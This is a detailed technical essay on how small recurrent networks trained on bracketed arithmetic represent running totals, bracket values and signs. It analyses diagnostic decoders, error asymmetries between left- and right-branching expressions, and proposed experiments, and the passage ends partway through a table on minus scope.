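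For the cumulative mode, Hupkes and colleagues report accuracies between 0.98 and 1.0 on expressions with up to five numbers, and 0.93 on L9. An L9 expression has 33 symbols, so the decoder gets the mode wrong about two or three times per expression. Some of these errors would be harmless, because the mode affects the running total only when a number arrives, and only nine of the 33 steps come right before a number. The papers also don't report how accurate a decoder would be if it always guessed the more common mode, which is needed to interpret these accuracies.

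The cumulative decoders were very accurate on fully left-branching expressions but had low accuracy on fully right-branching ones. The high accuracy is weak evidence about which strategy the network follows, because the running total and the bracket value are identical throughout a left-branching expression. The low accuracy counts against a perfect match with the cumulative strategy, because right-branching expressions should be easy under that strategy, which doesn't need its stored signs to solve them. The network's own errors show a similar pattern. The 2016 and 2018 papers interpret the asymmetry differently.

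Veldhoen and colleagues also report relatively high errors on short expressions, for the running total on L1 and the mode on L2, and conclude that the network departs from the cumulative strategy "at least at some points". The L1 result seems odd at first, because the running total is just the one number in the expression, and L1 made up a fifth of the network's training data.

One possible explanation is that the decoder uses one set of weights for all steps, and short expressions contribute few of those steps. If the decoder's training data had the same mix of lengths as the network's, an L1 expression would supply one hidden state for every 25 from an L7 expression, and L1 would make up less than 2% of all hidden states. A decoder could then do badly on L1 with almost no effect on its overall fit.

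The "relatively high" error on L2 was probably at most about 2%. The 2018 paper gives the same two correlations as the 2016 paper, which suggests that both describe the same network, and the 2018 paper's accuracy range for the mode, 0.98 to 1.0, includes L2.

### Decoded trajectories

An average score doesn't show where in an expression a decoder goes wrong. The group therefore also plotted the decoders' predictions symbol by symbol, next to the values each strategy requires, for two randomly chosen L9 expressions. One of them was

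`( ( ( -6 + 10 ) - ( ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 6 ) - -6 ) ) - ( 10 - ( 8 + 5 ) ) )`

which equals 9. After its nine numbers, the running total should be -6, 4, -1, 6, 12, 6, -4, 4 and 9. It changes only when a number arrives, so its graph is a series of jumps with flat stretches between them. The longest flat stretch inside the expression comes after the first 10, when the total stays at 4 through a closing bracket, a minus and three opening brackets.

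The bracket value instead drops from 4 to 0 at the first of those three opening brackets, goes through 5, -2, -8 and -2 over the next four numbers, and jumps to 6 when the bracket containing all four closes. In both plotted expressions, the decoded running total followed its target much more closely than the decoded bracket value did.

However, Hupkes and colleagues observe that the decoded running total changes smoothly at every symbol, including brackets and operators, even where its target is flat. They take this as a sign that the network integrates information more gradually than the cumulative strategy does, and that the hypothesis needs refining.

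The equation for the decoder helps to show how much weight this observation can bear. From one symbol to the next, the decoded value changes by

$$\hat{y}_t - \hat{y}_{t-1} = \mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_{t-1}).$$

The network must change its hidden state at a minus or a bracket, since these affect how it should treat later numbers. The decoded line stays flat only if the changes in the 15 units cancel exactly in the weighted sum, so some movement is expected in any network that doesn't keep the running total perfectly separate from everything else. The movement could mean that a number's effect on the total builds up over several symbols, as the paper suggests, or that the network has a stable total which the decoder reads out imprecisely. The plots alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

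### What the authors concluded, and for which networks

Veldhoen and colleagues judged from the decoding scores that the network was unlikely to implement "a fully recursive strategy employing a stack of intermediate results". In the later version, Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU's strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative one but deviates from it in the details. They cite the right-branching expressions and the smooth trajectories as evidence of these deviations. In their view, the cumulative strategy explains why the network does well on new expressions, handles lengths it never saw in training, and declines only mildly in accuracy as expressions get longer.

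The abstracts of both papers attribute the strategy to "the networks", but the published comparison covers only one GRU, the best-performing of 20. Veldhoen and colleagues noted in 2016 that performance was comparable across runs, except for the SRNs, but equally accurate networks can work differently. The best network may also have an unusually clean solution.

The published comparison leaves out the SRNs, which hadn't learned the task well enough for the question to make much sense. It also leaves out the LSTMs, a bigger omission because they did learn the task. Hupkes's dissertation covers the LSTMs, but the only decoders it reports for them are for minus scope. Its scores for the running total, the bracket value and the mode again come from a GRU.

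## Why the running total is easier to decode than the bracket value

For the best GRU, the decoded running totals correlated at 0.95 with the correct ones, compared with 0.52 for the bracket values. The network's strategy may not be the only cause of this gap. Any network that solves the task has to encode the running total in some form, but it can discard the bracket value. Training may also favour a linear code for the total, 15 units may be too few for a stack of numbers, and the bracket value may be a harder sequence to follow. The Amsterdam group didn't test these explanations separately, so most of what follows is derivation, supplemented by measurements on other networks.

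### What a perfect solver has to encode

When a network has read part of an expression, the answer will be the running total plus the remaining numbers, each with a sign that depends on the current mode, the stored modes and the symbols still to come. The language allows all the remaining numbers to be 0, and in that case the answer is the running total, whatever the signs are.

The beginnings `( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3` and `( 5 - ( ( 2 - 4` can both be completed with `) + 0 ) )`, and the answers are then their running totals, 6 and 7. A network that reached the same hidden state after both beginnings would give both expressions the same answer and get at least one wrong. A perfect solver must therefore reach different states after any two beginnings that the same symbols can complete, if their running totals differ. The argument holds approximately for an imperfect network: if two such beginnings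 had totals 10 apart and led to the same state, the network would be off by at least 5 on one of the completed expressions.

A recursive solver is no exception. Let $v_0, \dots, v_{k-1}$ be its stored results from oldest to newest, $m_1, \dots, m_k$ its stored modes written as +1 or -1, and $v_k$ its current bracket value. Its memory then determines the running total:

$$T = v_0 + m_1\bigl(v_1 + m_2(v_2 + \cdots + m_k v_k)\bigr).$$

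After the 3 in the worked example, ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), this gives 0 + (5 - (0 + (-1))) = 6, which matches the cumulative strategy's total.

Under either strategy, a network that succeeds at the task must represent the running total in some form, but not necessarily one that a linear decoder can read. A recursive network could keep the bracket value and the signs that apply to it in separate units, and a linear decoder can't multiply them together. The running total should decode poorly from such a network wherever brackets nest on the right, so the score of 0.95 counts against that design.

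The proof also doesn't cover pairs of beginnings that no single ending can complete, such as `( 5` and `( ( 5`. A perfect solver could encode the total in one direction when one bracket is open and in another when two are. A single linear decoder might then fail to recover the total, even though every state contained it.

No similar proof exists for the bracket value. Two beginnings can differ in bracket value and still lead to the same answer after every shared ending, as in the earlier example of `( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3` and `( 6 - ( ( 3 - 3`, so a perfect solver can ignore the difference. The low score for the bracket value is therefore better evidence of which strategy the network uses than the high score for the running total, because solvers of both types have to encode the running total, but only a recursive one has to keep the bracket value.

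### How low is a correlation of 0.52?

A network that had discarded the bracket value completely would still give its decoder a score above 0, because the two targets overlap. The size of this overlap can be calculated. Assume that the numbers are independent draws from -10 to 10, that plus and minus are equally common, and that the random bracketing favours neither left nor right. Take the variance of a single number, 36.7, as the unit. Summed over the 33 steps of an L9 expression and averaged over expressions, the product of the two targets comes to 41 and the squared running total to 153. The squared bracket value comes to about 75 if every way of splitting an expression in two is equally likely, or about 83 if all 1,430 bracketings are. The correlation between the targets is then

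$$\frac{41}{\sqrt{153 \cdot 75}} \approx 0.38 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{41}{\sqrt{153 \cdot 83}} \approx 0.36.$$

A decoder that could read only a clean running total would thus score about 0.37 on the bracket value. If the published 0.52 pools all steps the same way, the hidden state contains some additional linear information about the bracket value. The network could have this information without partial recursion, because after the first number in a bracket, the bracket value is that number, and the hidden state probably carries a trace of whatever the network has just read.

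The overlap is symmetric, so if the network linearly encoded only the bracket value, the running-total decoder would also score about 0.37, far below 0.95.

### The role of the output layer

The network's answer is a weighted sum of the final hidden state plus a bias, $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{h}_n + b_{\text{out}}$, where $n$ is the last step. At that step the running total and the bracket value both equal the answer, so an accurate network encodes both linearly. Training does not directly constrain how the network encodes either value at earlier steps.

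It may still have an indirect effect. The training expressions end after 1, 5, 13, 17 or 25 symbols, and no special symbol marks the end. If a network kept the total in some other form, it would have to recognise the last closing bracket and convert the total at that point. It can avoid this by keeping the total where the output layer reads it. Suppose that each number $x$ with sign $s$ changes the hidden state so that the weighted sum rises by $s \cdot x$, and that brackets and operators change the state only in ways that leave the sum alone. If the output starts at 0, then

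$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \cdot \mathbf{h}_t + b_{\text{out}} = T_t$$

at every step $t$. A linear decoder could recover the running total perfectly just by learning the output weights.

A recursive network could keep the bracket value in the same place, since that also ends up as the answer. But it would have to clear the value at each opening bracket and bring back the stored result, with the right sign, at the closing one. A running total changes only when a number arrives, at nine of the 33 symbols in an L9 expression. The output layer thus favours a linear code for whatever becomes the answer, and the simpler updates favour the running total over the bracket value. This is a plausible account of what training does, but the group didn't test it.

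A simple check would be to apply the trained output layer after every symbol and compare the result with both targets. In the worked example, the outputs after the four numbers should be 5, 3, 6 and -1 if the network stores the running total in a form the output layer can read, and 5, 2, -1 and 6 if it stores the bracket value that way. If the outputs match neither, the network must convert its code before the end of the expression. The check requires no further training, which avoids the objection that the decoder learned the arithmetic itself.

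The Amsterdam group doesn't report this check in its papers or in the dissertation chapter on arithmetic. The plots by Hupkes and colleagues offer one clue. The first unit follows the mode and has a negative output weight, so the output would shift at some minus signs, before the next number arrives, unless other units cancelled the change.

The closest measured parallel comes from networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained GRUs, LSTMs and two other recurrent designs with one label per review. They searched each network for hidden states that barely change when the input is zero. These states lay roughly along a line that was nearly aligned with the output weights. Positive words moved the state one way along this line,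 negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. In nearly all cases, the networks were mainly counting positive and negative words. They kept this running count in the output direction, although training included no targets partway through a review.

Later work added something like the cumulative mode. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, applied the output layer after every word of a few short test reviews. They found that "not" moves the hidden state off the line, which weakens or reverses the effect of positive and negative words. The state drifts back within 5 to 10 words, whereas an arithmetic network has to keep a mode until the relevant bracket closes, which can take much longer.

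Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also trained a GRU on an artificial task similar to the arithmetic one. Its inputs were whole numbers from -2 to 2, a "not" that reversed the sign of the next four inputs, and an "extremely" that doubled the next one. This network also kept its signed sum along a line. However, its training supplied the correct sum after every input, so the result doesn't show that training on final answers alone would have the same effect. The review networks are better evidence on that point, but reviews have no brackets and nothing like the bracket value to compare with the running total. The review networks therefore make the output-layer explanation more credible, but they don't show that it holds for arithmetic.

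A finer check would test single numbers. *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding* (2023) scores words by starting a sentiment network from a neutral state, feeding it one word and applying the output layer. Similarly, a researcher could stop an arithmetic network partway through an expression and feed it each of the 21 numbers in turn. If the output-layer explanation is right, the output should rise by that number when the mode is plus and fall by it when the mode is minus.

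### Storing signs and storing numbers

The recursive strategy's stored numbers take more memory than signs do. Just after the last number of an L9R expression, the seven stored numbers need $7 \log_2 21 \approx 31$ bits, while eight stored signs need at most 8 bits.

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) proves that a recurrent network needs memory proportional to $m \log k$ to generate nested brackets of $k$ kinds with at most $m$ levels of nesting, and that this much is enough. If each kind of bracket stands for a value on the stack, signs correspond to $k = 2$ and single numbers to $k = 21$, so storing a number takes about 4.4 times as much memory as storing a sign. The results of finished brackets need even more memory because they can take more values. The proof concerns what networks can represent, so it doesn't show which solution training will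 find.

Fifteen units may be enough to hold a stack of numbers. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) found in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* that all the common designs could store about one real number from their input per hidden unit. By that measure, a 15-unit network has room for the seven stored numbers and the current bracket value, with seven units left for signs.

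That comparison favors the recursive strategy, though. Collins and colleagues measured how well a network could store a single input vector, and they tuned the settings for each design and task over hundreds to thousands of training runs. An arithmetic network has to keep its stored numbers intact while it processes more symbols, then retrieve them in the right order. Limited capacity could therefore make a recursive solution harder to learn, though it doesn't rule one out.

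Capacity is also easy to vary. If limited capacity explains the result, larger networks should store bracket values more often, and the gap between the two decoding scores should shrink. The group's published comparison can't test this because all its recurrent networks have 15 units.

### A smoother target

The bracket value changes more from one symbol to the next than the running total does, because it also changes when brackets open and close. Under the assumptions used above for L9, the average squared change is about 6% of the mean square for the running total and between 60% and 70% for the bracket value. When a GRU's update gates mostly preserve the old state, its units change slowly, and a slowly changing target is easier to read from them. This could give the running total an advantage whatever the network computes.

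Gates make sudden resets possible, and Hupkes found that several reset gates in the best GRU were near 0 much of the time. It is unknown whether they close at opening brackets, but the network's design doesn't prevent it from following a target that resets.

Smoothness also can't explain how the decoder gets the signs right. A useful comparison, missing from the published experiments, would be to decode the sum of all the numbers so far with every minus ignored. This sum is as smooth as the running total, but on L9 the two have a correlation of only about 0.2. If the decoder scored 0.95 on the running total merely because the total is smooth, it should do about as well on this sum.

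### Does the network integrate numbers gradually?

Because the decoded running total drifts at brackets and operators, Veldhoen and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a hypothesis with more gradual accumulation would fit better. Neither their paper nor the 2018 version specifies how gradual the accumulation is or what rule it follows, so the suggestion is hard to test.

A precise version would have to specify how much of a number has entered the total $k$ symbols after the network reads it. If $g(k)$ is that fraction, the network's total at step $t$ is

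$$\hat{T}_t = \sum_{i:\, t_i \le t} s_i \, x_i \, g(t - t_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a number, $s_i$ is its sign and $t_i$ is the step at which it arrives. In the cumulative strategy, $g$ is 1 from the start. A simple gradual rule is that each symbol closes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the remaining gap, which gives $g(k) = 1 - (1 - \alpha)^{k+1}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, half of a number counts immediately, three quarters one symbol later and 97% after four symbols.

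This rule can be tested on L1, where the network must answer at the same step the number arrives. A network with $\alpha = 0.5$ would answer 4 when given 8, and its mean squared error on L1 would be about 9. A network that does well on L1 must therefore count a number in full immediately, at least when no bracket is open.

The rule also predicts that right-branching expressions are easier than left-branching ones. In L9R, eight closing brackets follow the last number and give it time to take full effect. In L9L, only one does, so a quarter of the last number would still be missing from the answer, giving a mean squared error of about 2.3. But the best GRU does much worse on right-branching expressions. Gradual integration might still occur, but it can't be the main source of the network's errors.

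Numbers could also have too much effect at first. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that a word's effect on the output of their review network starts large and shrinks to its lasting value over about 50 words. In the notation above, $g$ starts above 1 and then falls. A decoded line that drifts after each number could therefore reflect either a slow build-up or an early overshoot.

A precise hypothesis would also have to specify how well the network retains numbers over time. Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated how long an LSTM trained on reviews averaging about 175 words retained information. It lasted for roughly 1,000 words along the most persistent direction of the hidden state and about 100 along the next two. In L9R, the first number is the second of 33 symbols. To keep 95% of it until the end, an arithmetic network can lose no more than about 0.17% per symbol, which corresponds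 to a time constant of about 600 symbols. A faster leak would make the first numbers count too little, and slow integration of new input would do the same to the last ones.

A researcher could measure $g$ directly by running the network on two expressions that differ in a single number, such as a 3 in one and a 4 in the other, and subtracting one decoded total from the other at every step. The difference jumps to 1 or -1 and stays there if the network adds numbers immediately, but grows over several symbols if the network integrates them gradually. Drift caused only by the brackets and operators cancels out because they are the same in both expressions.

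## What the networks' errors say about the two strategies

Both strategies give the right answer to every expression, so correct answers can't show which one a network follows. Errors could help identify it, because a network that stores numbers might get different expressions wrong from one that stores only signs. The Amsterdam group compared its networks' errors by architecture and expression length and, for the best network of each architecture, by branching direction.

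### Errors by architecture and length

Hupkes plots the mean absolute error of 20 SRNs, 20 GRUs and 20 LSTMs on L1 through L9. The average error of the GRUs and LSTMs rises slowly with length, without jumping at L3, L6, L8 or L9, the lengths missing from the training data. Three of the SRNs already had a high error on L3, a sign that they had learned no structure. Even the best of the other 17 had an error well above the GRU and LSTM average.

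In 2018, Hupkes and colleagues plotted mean squared error instead, for the 20 GRUs and the 17 remaining SRNs. The choice matters when mistakes are rare but large. A network that is off by 2 on every expression has the same mean absolute error as one that is exact on nine expressions out of ten and off by 20 on the tenth, but their mean squared errors are 4 and 40. Giving a 10 the wrong sign produces an error of 20, so squared error is more sensitive to sign mistakes.

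The baseline of always answering 0 also makes larger errors on longer expressions. From L3 to L9, its squared error triples and its absolute error grows by a factor of about 1.7. A network whose error grew by the same factors would be no worse on L9 than on L3, relative to the spread of the answers.

### Left-branching, right-branching and the tree-shaped network

The best GRU's error was so much larger on L9R than on L9L that the group plotted the two on a logarithmic scale. The best TreeRNN, which receives the parse, had trouble with deep nesting in either direction.

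The TreeRNNs were trained on a different task, which was to decide whether the first of two expressions was smaller than, equal to or larger than the second. Six of the eight that Hupkes and colleagues trained were right 98% to 99% of the time, and the other two stayed at chance. To get numerical answers, the group froze the best TreeRNN and trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict an expression's value from the TreeRNN's vector for it, which has only two entries.

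Veldhoen and colleagues mention that noise may build up through the depth of the tree, which would explain why direction makes no difference to a TreeRNN. In both L9L and L9R, the two innermost numbers go through eight combinations, while each number in a balanced nine-number expression goes through at most four. The program that runs a TreeRNN also holds unfinished results until they are needed, so the network never has to keep them in its own vectors. A GRU must read the symbols in order and keep everything in one hidden state.

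The published L9L and L9R errors come from a single network per architecture, so they don't show how much the gap varies between GRUs.

### Does the cumulative strategy explain the results?

Hupkes and colleagues say the cumulative strategy explains why the GRU is highly accurate on new expressions, generalises to longer ones and declines only mildly in accuracy as length increases. The short version from July 2018 repeats the claim but leaves out the difference between left- and right-branching expressions.

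Both strategies are exact, so high accuracy on new expressions doesn't favour either one. Generalisation to longer expressions doesn't either, because neither listing refers to the length of the expression and both apply the same rules at every position. Both strategies need a deeper stack when brackets nest more deeply, but most L9 expressions are longer than anything in the training data without being more deeply nested. An L7 expression can have up to six brackets open at once. If all 1,430 bracketings of nine numbers are equally likely, 66% of L9 expressions never go beyond six, and if every way of splitting an expression in two is equally likely, 96% don't.

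A recurrent network can generalise to longer sequences without generalising to more deeply nested ones, as Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) showed in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* They used an artificial language whose sentences nest one noun-verb pair inside another, and each verb must agree in number with its own noun. Separate parameters of the grammar control how deeply the pairs nest and how many filler words separate them. Lakretz and colleagues trained six kinds of recurrent network, including SRNs, GRUs, LSTMs and two designs with a built-in stack. All six generalised to longer distances between noun and verb, but none generalised systematically to deeper nesting. A network could therefore do well on longer arithmetic expressions while handling only the nesting depths in its training data.

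Either strategy would also produce a mild decline in accuracy. If every addition introduces a small random error, the errors accumulate as expressions get longer, whether the network adds each number to a running total or to a bracket value. A better argument for the cumulative strategy is that it stores less, so its accuracy should fall more slowly. Testing this would require a recurrent network of the same size that is known to work recursively, which the group did not have. The only recursive network in the study, the TreeRNN, generalised to longer expressions better than the GRU, but it had the advantage of not having to store its own unfinished results.

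### Three readings of the asymmetry

The gap between L9L and L9R also appears in the decoders' accuracy. The group interpreted the gap differently each time they wrote about it.

In 2016, Veldhoen and colleagues called the gap between left- and right-branching expressions consistent with the difficulty of using a large stack. They wrote that left-branching expressions, unlike right-branching ones, "can be processed strictly locally". On this reading, one would expect the gap from a network that follows the cumulative strategy with an imperfect memory.

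Two years later, Hupkes and colleagues called the same pattern inconsistent with the cumulative strategy. In the listing, the stack is crucial for left-branching expressions because the procedure retrieves a mode from it before almost every new number. In right-branching expressions, all the retrievals come after the last number, when the answer is already complete. A cumulative network with a poor stack should therefore do worse on left-branching expressions, but the GRU does worse on right-branching ones. The paper does not explain the mismatch and calls for more research into which structures and operators are difficult for the network.

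Hupkes keeps the second reading in the dissertation and treats it as a reason to revise the hypothesis, suggesting that the network may use its stack only after a minus.

Paperno (2022), who worked outside the group, proposed in *On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models* that the GRU has probably memorised particular contents of the sign stack and the transitions between them. The GRU would then fail on right-branching expressions of an unseen depth because they need stack contents that did not occur in its training.

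### What each shape requires

The 2018 argument is based on how often the procedure uses its stack, but a network needs a stack only if the values it retrieves vary. In a left-branching expression, every stored sign is a plus, so a network can replace the stack with a fixed rule that sets the mode to plus at each closing bracket.

That rule also works on right-branching expressions, because no bracket closes before the last number. A solver with no stack can therefore get every L9L and L9R expression right by reversing its mode at each minus and resetting it to plus at each closing bracket.

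The stackless solver fails on mixed shapes. In ( 4 - ( ( 3 - 5 ) + 6 ) ), which equals 0, the mode must go back to minus when the inner bracket closes. The solver resets it to plus instead, adds the 6 and gets 12. It gets every shorter expression right, because L3 contains only the two extreme shapes.

The table compares this solver with a cruder one that ignores brackets and gives each number the sign of the operator just before it. The entries are mean squared errors, assuming all bracketings are equally likely and half the operators are minuses.

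| Procedure | L9L | L9R | All L9 shapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer 0 | 330 | 330 | 330 |
| Use the sign of the preceding operator | 0 | 513 | 411 |
| Reset the mode to plus at each closing bracket | 0 | 0 | 224 |
| Cumulative or recursive strategy, without mistakes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bracket-blind rule produces a very large gap between L9L and L9R, even though it follows neither strategy. It can't fully explain the gated networks' behavior, because on ordinary L9 expressions it does worse than always answering 0. But a network that occasionally falls back on it would show the same kind of gap.

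The stackless solver's errors grow with length because longer expressions more often require a stored minus. On the same assumptions, 10% of L4 expressions have a bracket that closes inside a subtracted part with more numbers to come, as do 21% of L5, 42% of L7 and 57% of L9 expressions. The share for the whole training set is only about one in seven, so most of the training data did not require the networks to learn a sign stack.

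Neither fully left-branching nor fully right-branching expressions test the sign stack, so the difference in error between them isn't evidence about how well the stack works. This weakens the 2018 interpretation, because left-branching expressions seem demanding only if every retrieval from the stack counts as a difficulty.

The 2016 reading is somewhat more plausible. Partway through a right-branching expression, the input doesn't show whether a bracket will close before the last number, so the network has to store each sign in case it is needed later. In a hidden state of 15 units, those unused signs could interfere with the running total or the current mode. Paperno's proposal also needs to include interference. If the network never retrieves the stack contents before a number, unfamiliar contents can't cause a wrong answer by themselves, but they could disturb the other things it is storing.

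### Why right-branching is hard under both strategies

Right-branching expressions also pose a difficulty that doesn't involve the stack, because the sign of each number depends on every minus before it. In ( a - ( b - ( c - ( d - e ) ) ) ), the signs are +, -, +, -, +, and a network that misses the first minus gets every later sign wrong. In the left-branching version, ( ( ( ( a - b ) - c ) - d ) - e ), missing the first minus affects only b.

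The difference is large even when mistakes are rare. Suppose that a cumulative solver mishandles each operator with probability $p$, so that its mode is reversed when it should stay the same, or the other way round. A number with the wrong sign shifts the answer by twice its value, which adds $4 \times 36.7 \approx 147$ to the expected squared error. In L9L, each mistake affects one number, because the next closing bracket resets the mode. In L9R, a number has the wrong sign if the solver has mishandled an odd number of the operators before it. The expected squared errors are

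$$E_{\text{L9L}} = 147 \cdot 8p, \qquad E_{\text{L9R}} = 147 \sum_{k=1}^{8} \frac{1 - (1-2p)^k}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.01$, these come to about 12 and 50, so a solver that gets 99% of operators right has more than four times the squared error on L9R.

Cumulative and recursive solvers that mishandle the same operators give the same wrong answers. Mistaking a minus for a plus slightly changes the expression, and both strategies solve the changed expression correctly. With the recursive strategy, the mistake spreads because the solver applies the wrong sign to a whole bracket at once.

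On L9R, the recursive solver must also keep seven numbers in memory until the brackets close, and any noise in them ends up in the answer. On L9L, all its stored results are 0. If anything, then, the recursive strategy predicts a larger gap between L9R and L9L than the cumulative strategy does.

Paperno's own experiments show that the gap can arise in a task with no running total. The network reads a phrase such as "Ann's child's friend" (left-branching) or "the friend of the child of Ann" (right-branching) and must name the person it refers to in a made-up world of four people. On the longest phrases in each experiment, LSTMs and GRUs averaged between 88% and 94% accuracy for left-branching phrases and between 9% and 35% for right-branching ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The left-branching scores also depended on a curriculum that introduced short phrases first.

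Paperno explains the difference by what a network has to remember. After "Ann's child", it needs to remember only which of the four people the phrase refers to. After "the friend of the child of", it needs a rule that assigns a person to each possible next name, and with four people there can be up to $4^4 = 256$ such rules. Right-branching arithmetic requires less memory. After `( a - ( b + ( c -`, the answer will be the running total plus or minus the value of whatever comes next, so the network needs to remember only a number and a sign. The two tasks are hard for different reasons, but both produce a left-right gap, so the gap is a poor guide to what a network is computing.

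### A test set that would separate the strategies

The simplest useful change is to remove the minuses. With only pluses, a cumulative solver adds up the numbers and can ignore the brackets, while a recursive solver still has to store a number whenever a bracket opens on the right. These four expressions all have the same numbers and the same value, 2:

| Expression | Numbers a recursive solver must store |
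| --- | --- |
| ( ( ( ( 3 + -6 ) + 8 ) + 2 ) + -5 ) | 0 |
| ( 3 + ( ( ( -6 + 8 ) + 2 ) + -5 ) ) | 1 |
| ( 3 + ( -6 + ( ( 8 + 2 ) + -5 ) ) ) | 2 |
| ( 3 + ( -6 + ( 8 + ( 2 + -5 ) ) ) ) | 3 |

A recursive network's error should rise from the first row to the last, while a cumulative network's error should stay about the same, apart from small effects of bracket position. With nine numbers in each expression, the count of stored numbers ranges from zero to seven while the length stays at 33 symbols. This adapts the method of Lakretz and colleagues, who varied depth while keeping the distance between words fixed.

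A researcher could then put the minuses back one at a time in L9R. If the GRU's trouble with L9R comes from tracking signs, the gap between L9R and L9L should be small without minuses and widen as they return. If it comes from storing numbers, most of the gap should already be there without minuses. This test would answer the 2018 paper's question about which operators are difficult, and none of the group's publications breaks the errors down this way.

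Testing the sign stack requires mixed shapes. Pairs such as ( 4 - ( ( 3 - 5 ) + 6 ) ) and ( 4 + ( ( 3 - 5 ) + 6 ) ) have the same brackets, but only the first requires a stored minus. A network without a sign stack would fail on the first and succeed on the second. Both full strategies store signs, so this comparison can show whether the network has a working sign stack, but not which strategy it follows.

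An average error also doesn't show which numbers the network handled wrongly. Lakretz and colleagues scored each verb separately and found that LSTMs often did well on the innermost and outermost verbs and poorly on those in between. The arithmetic equivalent is to keep the brackets and operators fixed, run the network on thousands of random choices of numbers, and fit a linear regression that predicts its answer from those numbers. For ( a - ( b + ( c + ( d + e ) ) ) ), the regression weights for a perfect network would be 1, -1, -1, -1 and -1.

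The two strategies should distort these weights differently. A cumulative network applies the minus to one number after another, so if its record of the mode gradually fades, the weight of b will be nearly right and the weight of e will be the least accurate. A recursive network applies the minus once, to the value of the whole bracket. If it has partly lost that sign, the weights of b, c, d and e should all shift by the same amount, perhaps to -0.6.

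Later in the dissertation, Hupkes describes another behavioural test, for networks that edit strings of symbols. It compares a network's output for a whole expression with its output when it has to process the parts separately first. In arithmetic, that would mean comparing ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ) with ( 5 - ( -1 + 7 ) ). The test doesn't carry over directly, because a cumulative solver would pass it as easily as a recursive one. Its running total is 6 after the 3 in the longer expression and also after the -1 in the shorter one.

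A better pair is ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ) and ( 6 - ( ( 3 - 3 ) + 7 ) ). After the third number, both have the same running total and the same signs, but different bracket values and different stored numbers. A cumulative network should be in nearly the same state for both and so make nearly the same error in its final answer. A recursive network has different numbers in memory at that point, so its errors are less likely to match.

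## A refined hypothesis: tracking the scope of minus signs

The mode decoders showed that the best GRU tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. They didn't show how the network computes this, which requires some memory of earlier signs. Hupkes proposed two forms this memory could take and tested for one of them in the 2020 dissertation, using LSTMs as well as GRUs.

### Two ways to store signs

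The cumulative listing given earlier stores the mode at every opening bracket. Hupkes doubts that the networks do this, given how easy they find left-branching expressions. The alternative is to start storing signs only once a bracket follows a minus. The dissertation describes this shorter stack in a sentence and a few traces. Written as steps, it could work like this:

```
result = 0, mode = +, stack empty
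for each symbol:
    "("     if it follows a minus, or the stack is not empty:
                push mode
    ")"     if the stack is not empty: pop mode
            otherwise: mode = +
    "+"     do nothing
    "-"     switch mode to its opposite
    number  result = result (mode) number
return result
```

This gives the same answers as the full stack. Outside all subtracted brackets, the mode is always plus when a bracket opens, unless the bracket directly follows a minus. The procedure therefore doesn't need to store those pluses. If a bracket closes while the stack is empty, the procedure can set the mode to plus.

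The table shows both versions applied to two of Hupkes's examples, ( ( ( ( 3 - 1 ) - -5 ) - 4 ) - 2 ) and ( 3 + ( 4 - ( 5 + ( 1 + -3 ) ) ) ), whose values are 1 and 4. (The dissertation's caption calls the second expression left-branching, but it is right-branching.) The mode is the same under both versions.

| Step | First expression | Mode | Full stack | Short stack | Second expression | Mode | Full stack | Short stack |
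| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ( | + | + | empty | ( | + | + | empty |
| 2 | ( | + | + + | empty | 3 | + | + | empty |
| 3 | ( | + | + + + | empty | + | + | + | empty |
| 4 | ( | + | + + + + | empty | ( | + | + + | empty |
| 5 | 3 | + | + + + + | empty | 4 | + | + + | empty |
| 6 | - | - | + + + + | empty | - | - | + + | empty |
| 7 | 1 | - | + + + + | empty | ( | - | + + - | - |
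| 8 | ) | + | + + + | empty | 5 | - | + + - | - |
| 9 | - | - | + + + | empty | + | - | + + - | - |
| 10 | -5 | - | + + + | empty | ( | - | + + - - | - - |
| 11 | ) | + | + + | empty | 1 | - | + + - - | - - |
| 12 | - | - | + + | empty | + | - | + + - - | - - |
| 13 | 4 | - | + + | empty | -3 | - | + + - - | - - |
| 14 | ) | + | + | empty | ) | - | + + - | - |
| 15 | - | - | + | empty | ) | - | + + | empty |
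| 16 | 2 | - | + | empty | ) | + | + | empty |
| 17 | ) | + | empty | empty | ) | + | empty | empty |

In the first expression, the full stack supplies a plus before each of the last three numbers, while the short stack stays empty. In the second, the full stack grows to four signs and the short stack to two. (Hupkes's own trace of the short stack has a plus in place of the second minus, apparently because it records the operator before each bracket instead of the mode. That also works, since the mode follows from whether the number of stored minuses is odd or even.)

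The short stack saves little memory in the worst case. On L9, the full stack can grow to eight signs and the short one to seven. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* gives an explicit design for an LSTM that stores a stack of two-valued items with two units per item. With that design, the full stack would take 16 units and the short one 14, while the arithmetic networks had 15 units for everything, including the running total. Trained networks may store signs more compactly. The short stack's main advantage is that it is often empty.

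### Decoding minus scope

The short stack requires a network to know when it is inside a minus scope, meaning inside a bracket that is being subtracted. Hupkes trained decoders for two features of this kind. One is whether the current symbol lies inside at least one minus scope. The other is how many brackets must still close before the network is outside all of them. In ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), they take these values:

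| Symbol | ( | 5 | - | ( | ( | 2 | - | 3 | ) | + | 7 | ) | ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside a minus scope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
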